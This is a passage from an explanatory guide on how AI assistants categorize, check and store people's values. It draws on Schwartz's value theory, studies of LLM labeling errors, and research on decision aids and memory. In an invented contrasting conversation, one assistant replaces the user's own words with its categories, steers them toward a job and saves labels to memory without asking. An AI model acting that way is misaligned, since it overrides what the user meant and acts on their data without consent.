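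People who fill in the questionnaire never rate "security" or "tradition" directly. They read 57 one-sentence descriptions of a person, three for each value, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for nature. They rate how much that person is like them from 1 to 6. As in the value-shift experiment, researchers often subtract a person's average rating to get the score:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of its 3 ratings} - \text{average of all 57 ratings}$$

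If someone's ratings for personal security average 5.0 and all their ratings average 4.2, their score for personal security is +0.8. The scores show a person's priorities relative to each other, so one score can rise only if others fall.

### What the framework offers and what it assumes

Researchers have checked whether people's answers fit these categories, which nobody has done for headings that an assistant makes up during a chat. In the 2012 study, 6,059 mostly well-educated people in ten countries answered the questionnaire. Their answers supported all nineteen values and most of the predicted order around the circle, although benevolence and universalism were reversed. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch tested a revised version with 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority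 of groups. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that it measured all nineteen consistently among 9,590 people in China.

The testing also showed that some questions about tradition, one of the original ten values, were about modesty and being satisfied with what one has. People's answers to these weren't closely related to their answers about customs and religion, so Schwartz and colleagues made humility a separate value. They split security in two because its parts predicted different things. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society were more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while concern for personal safety didn't predict their views on it.

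A standard set of categories lets researchers compare people, or the same person at two times, as the 2026 value-shift experiment did with Schwartz's four groups. But *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* warns that comparing countries' average scores on an older, 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire may not be meaningful.

For someone choosing between two cities, the framework is more useful as a checklist. None of the five headings in the invented example is obviously about stimulation or pleasure. An assistant that noticed this could ask whether anything about the new city excites them, and they might remember they had always wanted to live by the sea.

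Using the framework to describe a person, rather than to prompt them, depends on several assumptions. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation. That may be true in general but not of a particular decision. For someone who learned their trade from their father, practising it could be both an exercise of independence and a family tradition. An assistant that relied on Schwartz's circle of values might tell them they had to choose between the two.

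Schwartz's values also describe motives but not whom or what those motives concern. "Looking after Mum" and "the kids" both become benevolence–caring, so a job that was good for the children and bad for Mum would have no clear score on that value.

An assistant also can't turn questionnaire scores into weights for a decision, because basic values apply across situations, while weights depend on how much the options in that decision differ.

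Other psychologists categorize values differently. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compares Schwartz's 19 values with several alternatives, including one with 18 values in six types. An assistant that uses Schwartz's headings has chosen one of several tested frameworks.

### How accurately models sort statements

Even when a framework suits a person, a model can describe their values poorly by putting their statements in the wrong categories. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of Schwartz's ten original values each text expressed most clearly. The models saw the names of the values without definitions. Their first choice matched the reference label 68% of the time, and their top three included it 89% of the time.

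Some of this disagreement occurs because the task is hard. Two people who labelled the same text chose the same value only 62% of the time, even with definitions to consult. The reference labels came from two other models that agreed with each other, so a label that differs from the reference isn't always wrong.

Many of the errors ran mainly in one direction, which random confusion wouldn't produce. Models labelled 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity, but only 2.3% of the conformity texts as tradition. They often classed an inherited custom as obedience. If an assistant did this with the Sunday table, it would describe something the person loves as an obligation, and might suggest that moving away would be a relief. Models also tended to label security as power, because they treated protecting people as controlling them.

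Together, the errors led the models to overstate the share of texts about openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understate the share about conservation by 3.0 points. An assistant that inferred someone's values from many small remarks could make them seem more open to change than they are.

These models had to choose one of the ten values, so they couldn't answer that a text fitted none of them. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) allowed that answer when it used GPT-4o to judge which of the ten values appeared in story morals written by people and by models. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model-written ones. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. Both judges found that human morals fitted the framework less well, but their figures differed widely, so whether a remark counts as a residual can depend on which model sorts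 it.

### How people judge an AI's account of their values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had a model describe people using Schwartz's nineteen values, then showed those people the descriptions. Twenty participants texted with "Day", a companion built on Claude Sonnet 4. They sent an average of 159 messages over 24 days, though individual participation ranged from about one week to more than seven. Day's instructions were to chat like a curious friend and didn't mention values, so people talked about work, food, games and whatever was worrying them.

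Participants also completed the 57-item questionnaire. A language model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, based on the chats, and gave a reason for every answer. It chose the same rating as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, so the model's rate was only about 20 percentage points higher. Across the values, the two sets of scores had a moderate rank correlation of about 0.58.

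The researchers also calculated a weighted kappa for each value:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often the person answered $i$ and the model answered $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Squaring the difference makes a three-point miss count nine times as much as a one-point miss. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

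| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Security–personal | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Power–dominance | 23.8% | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power–resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

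The percentages can mislead, as the last row shows. The model was usually close on self-direction–thought, but its kappa was almost zero. This can happen when nearly everyone gives a high rating, because a model that also rates everyone highly will be close without distinguishing between them.

The model tended to rate self-direction higher than people rated it themselves, and tradition lower. Yun and colleagues suspect that the model learned this bias from its training data, and the Russian study's overstatement of openness to change fits that explanation. The chats probably contributed too. Only 6% of the topics the software extracted from them concerned culture, and the model sometimes gave values low ratings because people hadn't mentioned them. One man, for example, rated living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2.

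The model had particular trouble scoring face and power. One woman had told the chatbot, Day, that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model scored avoiding shame 6 for her, the maximum. She gave it 3 because she didn't much care what others thought of her. The model had treated feeling ashamed as the same thing as worrying about one's public image. It gave another participant 5 for wanting power over people because he enjoyed provoking reactions from Day. He saw this as curiosity and rated himself 2. In a third case, it cited a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that someone didn't care about being rich.

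In the interviews, participants compared a chart of their own questionnaire answers with one of the model's answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 thought their own answers gave the better picture. The other five preferred the model's chart and may have been right, since one had misread some of the questions and another said she tended to pick the middle of any scale.

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. At least eight of them must have preferred the chart from their own answers. These views are compatible, because a model can understand something about a person and still describe them less well than they describe themselves. But the number of people convinced is weak evidence of how accurate the descriptions were.

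One reason is that a good explanation can change the answer it is supposed to justify. When the man who valued a stable country read that it was "not really something I think about", he decided the model was right. He may have learned something about himself or been swayed by fluent wording into giving up a value he held. Another participant had a better reason to reconsider. The model rated her concern for nature at 2 and she had rated it at 5, but she admitted she wasn't doing much about it. She could check the model's rating against her own life, while he had only the fact that the subject hadn't come up.

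People also find general statements fairly easy to accept. In another part of the study, a model answered questions about wealth, community and personal matters as if it were the participant. Even when it used random values, participants rated its answers about 3.5 out of 6 on average for sounding "like me", and some said the answers were general enough to suit anyone. Answers based on the chats averaged between 4.8 and 5.0, but some of that gain came from copying how people write, since participants were rating tone and opinion together. An assistant that copies someone's phrasing may therefore seem to understand their values better than it does.

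The sample was small, and participants were between 20 and 29. The researchers recruited them through personal and professional networks, and many were starting courses or jobs or moving to another country. Someone who has worked in one trade for decades might talk about tradition more, or be harder to persuade. The chat companion ran on a model that is now well out of date, so the error rates may not apply to current assistants, although the difference between feeling understood and being described accurately probably still applies.

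### Frameworks built from the bottom up

Researchers can also build the categories from what people say. *Growth First, Care Second?* did this with 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums on careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in one to four words. For a post by a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the model labelled the choice "Fulfillment" versus "Stability".

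The researchers then grouped the 2,288 resulting values with the algorithm from *Values in the Wild*. "Perseverance in Love", for example, went into "Loyalty in Relationship", then "Commitment", and finally "Benevolence & Connection". The hierarchy has 175 categories at the next level up, then 33, then four:

- Exploration & Growth
- Security & Stability
- Achievement & Impact
- Benevolence & Connection

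The four groups closely resemble Schwartz's, and the researchers take this as a sign that the framework makes sense. The resemblance is weaker support than it seems, because they chose the number four in advance. Schwartz's theory also probably appeared many times in the training data of GPT-4o, which named the groups.

The choice of level affects which conflicts are visible. With 33 categories, "security vs. stability" was the fourth most common conflict in the women's forum. With four categories, security and stability fall into the same one, so a person torn between them would seem to have no conflict.

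The researchers used the four top categories to find out which values models favour. They had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose an option in every dilemma, and calculated how often each value beat each of the others. A value's overall winning rate is the average of its three results:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\left(R_{ij} + R_{ik} + R_{il}\right)$$

$R_{ij}$ is the share of dilemmas between values $i$ and $j$ in which the model chose the option for $i$. All three models favoured Benevolence & Connection least. They preferred Exploration & Growth to Benevolence & Connection and to Security & Stability, but its lead over Achievement & Impact was too small to be reliable. These preferences don't show that the models gave bad advice, because nobody knows which option would have been better for the people who posted the dilemmas. But an assistant with the same leaning might recommend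 moving to a new city to someone whose reasons for staying are their mum, their kids and Sunday family meals, even if it had sorted all of that person's values correctly.

The *psycho-lexical approach* is an older way to build a framework from the bottom up, based on the assumption that people develop words for whatever matters to them. Researchers collect value words from dictionaries, remove duplicates, have people rate the rest, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this process to describe the values of language models. They took the value words from text that models had written, and measured 33 models under 21 sets of instructions.

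The five resulting factors were social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They correctly predicted which of two models was safer in 87% of pairs, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups and 74% for his ten values. A framework built from a particular kind of material may therefore describe that material better than a general framework does. But these factors describe models, and there is no reason to expect them to suit a person deciding where to live.

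Even this mostly automatic method involved choices about which values to keep and what to call the factors. When two words overlapped, the software kept the more frequent one. In the paper's example, it kept "well-being" and dropped "health", though someone with a bad back might prefer to keep "health". Ye and colleagues also removed some values to make the factors clearer. The factor they named "rule-following" includes efficiency and realism, which many people value without caring much about rules.

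Neither framework consists of people's own words. GPT-4o wrote the labels for the Reddit dilemmas, and Ye and colleagues used text by models throughout.

### Translating "not owing anyone"

The invented example shows what a translation can keep and lose. Suppose the assistant asks what "not owing anyone" means. The person says they have paid their own way since they were seventeen and are proud of it. They owe their brother money, and since lending it, he has started telling them how to look after their mother. When they were a child, their father borrowed from the neighbours and then crossed the street to avoid them.

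The phrase therefore carries pride, independence and a family history, as well as the ordinary wish to have enough money. The assistant could reasonably translate it in several ways:

| Label | What it keeps | What it loses or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial security | Having enough money | Loses the pride, the brother's interference and the father |
| Schwartz's personal security | Feeling safe | Loses the pride and the independence, and adds physical safety |
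| Schwartz's self-direction–action | Nobody else having a say | Loses the money and the father |
| Schwartz's face | Not being humiliated as the father was | Loses the independence, and may add a concern for appearances |

Classing a dislike of debt under personal security has some official support. Schwartz's older survey included an item on returning favours and avoiding indebtedness, which the 2012 paper places under that heading, while it places being independent and self-reliant under self-direction. An assistant that followed the paper closely would separate this person's dislike of debt from their independence, although they had been delighted to discover that their trade and their dislike of debt were both about independence.

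The label can also change the advice. Suppose the new employer offers a loan to pay off the brother and promises to cancel it after three years. The loan is close to free money under "financial security" but looks much worse under "self-direction–action", because the person couldn't easily leave the job for three years. In the person's own terms, they would just owe somebody else. If the assistant settles on "financial security" without mentioning the alternatives, which is a case of ambiguity collapse, the person may not notice that the loan conflicts with what they said.

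There is also a good case for translating personal values into standard terms. "Not owing anyone" means a great deal to this person, but a debt adviser would learn very little from it, while "financial security" would at least lead to a discussion of repayments and savings. A general label is also more private, since the person may want help with a budget without telling anyone about their father.

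Trying out labels can also help the person understand their own phrase. If the assistant asks whether it is partly about face, they might say, "No, I don't care who knows. I care that he thinks he can tell me what to do." Even though they rejected the label, they now know that their brother's interference bothers them more than the embarrassment. That could suggest options unrelated to the new job, such as repaying him with a bank loan. The interest might make this worse for their financial security, but they would no longer owe money to someone who interferes in decisions about their mother.

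An assistant can get most of these benefits while keeping the person's original words. It can leave "not owing anyone" as the heading and write "partly money, partly independence" beside it. It can then use the part about money when it fills in a budget, and ask about independence when the employer offers the loan.

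## Checking the new categories and storing them

Once an assistant has grouped a person's values, it can check the result with them before either of them relies on it. Each of the six steps below helps to answer one or more of the four questions for judging new headings: whether the person can trace them, whether they keep the distinctions the person would act on, whether they reappear in a second grouping, and whether the person can explain a changed decision. Nobody has tested the six steps together, and some are supported only by reasoning.

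| Step | Question it helps to answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Show where each of the person's phrases went | Tracing | Reasoning only |
| List the residuals | Tracing and distinctions | Reasoning, because few tools allow it |
| Offer a second grouping of equal standing | Endorsement | Indirect, from a small study of software design |
| Test both groupings on a real decision | Distinctions and explanation | Trials of medical decision tools, for showing people which option fits their values |
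| Ask again later | Endorsement and explanation | Indirect, from an experiment in which people's priorities shifted back |
| Keep the original wording and a way back | Tracing | Reasoning only |

### From the person's words to the headings

The assistant can start with a table that has a row for each thing the person said. In the invented example, suppose the person also said that moving would mean finding a new doctor, and that their current one "knows my back".

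| The person's words | New heading | Note |
|---|---|---|
| looking after Mum | the life here | |
| the kids | the life here | |
| the Sunday table | the life here | includes neighbours and old workmates |
| my trade | my trade | the work itself, not promotion |
| not owing anyone | not owing anyone | partly money, partly independence |
| "knows my back" | none yet | could be about the doctor or about health |

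The first column lets the person see whether anything is missing, and the second lets them spot a heading they never suggested. The notes show what the assistant took each phrase to mean. If the assistant had read "my trade" as a wish for promotion, the person could correct that before it affected the comparison of jobs.

The last row holds what didn't fit the other categories. An assistant that had to categorize everything would probably put the doctor under "the life here" and count it as one more reason to stay. But the person's real concern may be their back, and a supervisor's job might be easier on it than ten more years of manual work. Leaving the row open prompts the assistant to ask about it.

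Few tools leave room for concerns that don't fit their categories. Patient decision aids, which are booklets or websites that set out the options for a medical decision, often include an exercise to help people work out what matters to them. *Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods* (2016) reviewed 98 such exercises and found that most didn't let people add their own concerns. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) found only three studies out of 50 in which people could add to the list. Researchers therefore have little evidence on whether adding concerns leads to better decisions.

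### Offering a second grouping

People seldom question a grouping that looks finished. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, using software that builds a custom screen, such as an event planner, on request. The researchers asked ten people what they would change about some ready-made screens and received 332 requests. Yet participants often said a polished look had stopped them from thinking of changes. One said he would have known the design was still open if he had seen plain boxes.

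In a follow-up study, 12 people used software that marked choices it had made for them and let them change those choices. They acted on 139 of the 330 marks. Of the preferences they rated, 63% had occurred to them only when they saw a mark. They generally preferred marks that proposed an alternative over marks that only signalled uncertainty. They found the marks they ignored about as welcome as the ones they used, sometimes because seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they had.

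Choosing a screen layout is much easier than describing your values, and seeing an option may give someone a preference they didn't have before. Still, the study suggests that an assistant will learn more by offering a second grouping than by asking "Is this right?" It also suggests presenting the headings as a plain draft instead of a finished chart.

The second grouping should divide the list differently, since new names for the same groups would give the person little to compare. The assistant could offer these two:

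- the life here (Mum, the kids, the Sunday table); my trade; not owing anyone
- people who depend on me (Mum, the kids); the Sunday table; what I'm proud of (my trade, not owing anyone)

Both sets of categories have three headings and include the person's own words. The assistant shouldn't say which set it prefers. If it called the second one "another way to look at it", the person would probably take the first as the real answer.

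### Testing the groupings on a decision

The person can then use both groupings to compare real options, such as the earlier offer with weekdays away and weekends at home. On a scale from 0 to 100, that offer scores 0 for Mum, 0 for the kids and 100 for the Sunday table. Under the first grouping, "the life here" averages 33, which looks like a partial loss. Under the second, "people who depend on me" gets 0 and "the Sunday table" gets 100. The second grouping shows a distinction the person would probably act on, perhaps by asking for two weekdays at home.

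Trials of patient decision aids provide the best evidence that it helps to show people how their options fit their values. *Clarifying Values* reviewed randomised trials of 43 exercises. In the 11 trials with usable results, people who did an exercise were 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their stated values (95% confidence interval, 2 to 6 points). The exercises also made people feel slightly less torn about the decision, by a fifth of a standard deviation.

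The most successful exercises used decision analysis. People said how much each feature of the treatments mattered to them, and the exercise calculated which treatment fitted their answers, much as the additive model does. *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* (Witteman, Julien and colleagues, 2020) reports six online experiments that tested 11 strategies with a total of 6,694 Americans, who all imagined facing the same medical decision. Two common exercises, listing pros and cons and rating how much things mattered, made people feel less torn but didn't bring their choices closer to their values. Strategies that calculated which option fitted people's values did bring their choices closer, and made them feel less torn in the experiments that measured it.

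A person can therefore feel clearer without choosing any better, and may also choose better without feeling clearer. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, asked 282 Dutch adults who had had other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. One group first compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, another ranked six features of treatments by importance, and a third did no exercise. The group that compared treatments felt no clearer than the others, but the odds that their choice matched their values were more than twice those of the group that did no exercise.

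That last result is tentative because the researchers decided to measure the match only after collecting the data. They also inferred people's values from the 12 comparisons in one group but from rankings in the other two, so the comparisons may have measured values more accurately without improving people's choices.

The 2021 review acknowledges a similar weakness in the evidence for decision analysis. The exercise tells people which option fits their answers, and the trial then counts how many choose it, so some may simply be following the tool. An assistant might change "my trade" to "Career" and then show the person that moving fits their values. If they then moved, a trial that used the same headings would count this as a success. The assistant should therefore agree the headings with the person before showing which option fits best under them.

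Many of these trials also used imaginary decisions. When 407 parents were deciding whether to have a child vaccinated against flu, a decision-analysis exercise did not affect how well their choices matched their values. Van Til and colleagues call the overall evidence limited and mixed. Only two of their 50 studies measured people's intended choices both before and after the exercise.

Open discussions about what mattered to the patient were the exercises closest to an ordinary chat. Trials of these discussions didn't show strong results, although some researchers consider an unhurried conversation the ideal method. The patients were talking with people, so an assistant might do better or worse, but the results are a reason to follow the conversation with a comparison of the options.

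### Checking what the assistant has inferred

An assistant can also check whether it has understood someone by predicting their judgement of a new case. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that uses guided reflection to make a personal model of one value. In the larger of two studies, 21 people defined respectful behaviour for a computer character that picks apples in a field divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. The system worked in four steps:

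1. The person looked at a few varied examples and explained whether the character was being respectful.
2. A language model guessed which features the person was using to decide, and suggested others they could consider.
3. The person said whether those features mattered, and could go back to the start if their view had changed.
4. The system asked about the new example it was least sure of.

It calculated its uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers:

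$$U = 1 - |p_{\text{respectful}} - p_{\text{disrespectful}}|$$

If the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, $U$ is 1. If it gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, $U$ is 0.1. An assistant could likewise ask about whatever it is least sure how to categorize. For example, it could ask, "Would the Sunday table still matter to you if only the neighbours came?"

A language model then read the whole conversation and judged new examples. Its balanced accuracy was 68%, compared with 59% for a version without the guided reflection. Guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people considered dilemmas for self-driving cars, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how current assistants would perform.

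The participants meant different things by "respectful". One considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features. An assistant that stored "values respect" for all of them would have lost most of what they said.

The system's guesses and suggestions also influenced the definitions they were supposed to help describe, and several people revised their idea of respect after reading them. Participants judged the test examples after the conversation, so part of the improvement may have come from people adopting the system's ideas. Some may have preferred their new definitions for good reasons. But this influence is another reason for an assistant to record a person's own account before suggesting anything.

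In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people edit a model's inferences about them. Participants made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas (450 people) or between films (449 people). A language model had already written ten qualities for the dilemmas, such as "social harmony", and ten for the films, such as "emotional depth". After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the choice suggested they liked or disliked. One group could keep or remove each statement, while another could change its strength on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

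The researchers then compared two profiles of each person, one that used their edits and one that used only their choices. The table shows how much the edits improved predictions of the person's other choices, and how strongly people preferred the edited profile on a six-point scale where zero would mean no preference.

| Subject and type of edit | Change in accuracy | Preference for the edited profile |
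|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change the strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (could be chance) | +1.07 |
| Films, change the strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

Editing improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and it helped most when the model had seen few choices. This is encouraging for assistants, which often know little about a person's past decisions. But people preferred the edited profile in all four cases, including the one where editing didn't improve accuracy. Their approval may therefore mean that the profile is accurate, or only that they recognise their own corrections.

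Participants also couldn't rename the qualities or add new ones. Someone who thought "tradition adherence" was the wrong name for a Sunday lunch could remove it or lower its strength, but couldn't write "the Sunday table" instead. For personal values, people need to be able to edit the headings.

### Asking again later

In the value-shift experiment, the change in priorities had disappeared by the next task, so a grouping that someone accepts at the end of a long chat might look wrong to them the next morning. When the assistant asks again, it should first ask the person what matters to them without showing the old headings, because they may just agree with those. If their answer has changed, the assistant can show them both lists and ask why.

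Nobody knows the best interval for repeating these exercises. Van Til and colleagues raise the question, but few of the studies they reviewed dealt with changing preferences. In one trial in *Clarifying Values*, an exercise didn't reduce regret until a year after people acted on their decision, so an early check can also miss a benefit.

Asking too often probably doesn't help. In the study of custom screens, people acted on 24% of marks the first time they saw them, but on only 13–15% of the marks they had passed over and then saw again. Part of that drop must be because people had already dealt with the marks they cared about. It still makes sense for an assistant to ask again only when there is a reason, such as a new offer or a deadline for accepting the job.

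### How a stored summary hardens

A grouping made for one decision can influence many others if the assistant saves it. Suppose its memory contains the note "Prioritises family, career growth and financial security". A month later, the person asks about an evening course in restoring old joinery. The assistant reads the note and asks whether the course would help their career. The person answers that it probably wouldn't lead to promotion. The assistant then adds "weighing courses by career benefit" to its notes. The new note appears to confirm the old one, although both came from the assistant's wording.

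In *Memory Summary cannot replace Saved Memories for creative work*, a user on OpenAI's forum made a similar complaint about summaries that misread a story or character: "A summary is not neutral when it affects future responses." One complaint can't show how often this happens, but the reasoning applies equally to a summary of someone's values.

People may not know that a note exists. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had directly asked for only 4.64% of them, almost the same share as Dash and colleagues found in a separate set of donated data. The study contrasts this with OpenAI's statement, on a help page from around February 2026, that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Users could correct notes afterwards, but only if they thought to look for them.

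ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* describes a page where users can review the summary, update details and correct mistakes. It also gives results from OpenAI's own tests:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

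These are large improvements, though the scores for preferences and accuracy over time are still far from perfect. None of the three scores measures whether a summary divides up a person's values the way that person would. An assistant could do well on all three by remembering "career growth" perfectly and applying it every time, even though the person had said "my trade".

According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, users can tell ChatGPT when something is wrong or out of date, and can edit the summary or an individual saved memory when those controls are available. They can also see the sources behind a personalised reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, and may be able to mark one as not relevant. The list may not include everything that influenced the reply, so a person who doesn't find "career" there can't be sure that the word had no effect. Claude's separate memory files make it possible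 to correct one topic without changing the others.

Because a summary can leave out details, a person who wants to keep their exact wording should save it separately. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* recommends saved memories for anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind. The assistant could propose a note like this:

> On 3 May, we discussed a job offer in another city. The user said they valued "looking after Mum, the kids, the Sunday table, my trade, not owing anyone". For that decision only, we grouped the first three as "the life here". We haven't yet grouped their doctor, who "knows my back". Ask the user before using these headings for anything else.

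A later reader can see from the date that the note may be outdated, and from the decision what the headings were for. The person can use the original phrases to undo the grouping. A note like this also contains more personal detail than "values family", and someone may not want a company to store their mother's situation or their debts. They can keep the note in their own file and paste it into a chat when they need it, or ask the assistant to save nothing.

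### One conversation, two ways

The following conversations are invented. Both begin with the five original headings and the offer of a supervisor's job in another city.

In the version where the assistant imposes its categories, it replies, "Your priorities are Family, Career and Financial security. The new job is better for two of the three, so it looks like the stronger choice." The person says they suppose so, but they would miss the work itself. The assistant answers, "It's natural to be nervous about a big step in your career," and offers to draft an acceptance letter. It saves a note that the user prioritises career growth and financial security.

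In the version where the assistant checks, it writes, "Here are two ways to group what you told me. Is either close, and is anything missing?" It lists the two groupings from earlier in this section, with the person's own phrases in brackets. The person picks "the life here, my trade, not owing anyone" and adds that their doctor knows their back. The assistant asks whether that is about the doctor or their health. The person isn't sure, so the assistant lists the remark separately.

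The assistant then says, "Staying looks better for the life here and for your trade, and the new job looks better for not owing anyone. Does that match how you see it?" The person says yes, and that they would stay if they could find another way to pay back their brother. The assistant suggests working out a repayment plan. Before saving anything, it shows them the dated note and asks whether they want to keep it.

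| Where the two differ | Version that imposes | Version that checks | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the headings | Replaces the person's phrases | Shows the phrases under each heading | Tracing |
| "I'd miss the work itself" | Treats it as nerves about a career | Has already kept "my trade" as a heading | Distinctions |
| Number of groupings | One, called "your priorities" | Two, with neither recommended | Endorsement |
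| Reason for the choice | The job wins on two headings out of three | The person would stay if they could repay their brother | Explanation |
| Memory | Saves its own labels unasked | Shows the person's words and asks first | Tracing |

The assistant in the second version could still be wrong. The person may have picked the first grouping because it came first, and the phrase "the life here" may make staying sound more appealing than it would feel day to day. But the person has seen enough to object, and can use the note to review the list later.

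### What checking costs

The full procedure takes time and effort. In the medical studies, people took from under three minutes to over half an hour to complete an exercise. The guided conversations about respect averaged 16 minutes, and those about self-driving cars averaged 18. Each conversation covered a single topic, while someone choosing between two cities has several to consider.

A careful exercise may also make a decision harder for some people. In the lung cancer experiment, people who considered themselves good with numbers felt more torn, less clear and more mentally burdened after comparing pairs of treatments than similar people who did no exercise. The opposite was true for people who considered themselves less good with numbers. These results came from exploratory analyses, but they are a reason not to put every user through the same steps.

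Someone who wants a quick list for a journal or a few words for a profile may reasonably not want to check the categories. A short list with their own phrases in brackets is enough for them, since it takes only a few extra seconds to read and requires no answer. The assistant should still ask before saving the headings to memory, because a later conversation may be about something more serious.

Twenty minutes of checking is worth spending on a decision that is expensive or hard to undo, such as moving away from a parent who needs care. The assistant can say why it is asking ("I may have changed your meaning when I shortened this") and let the person stop at any time. If the person has patience for only one question, the assistant should ask about the heading that would change the recommendation if it were wrong. In the invented example, it would ask, "When you say 'my trade', do you mean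 the work itself or getting on in it?"
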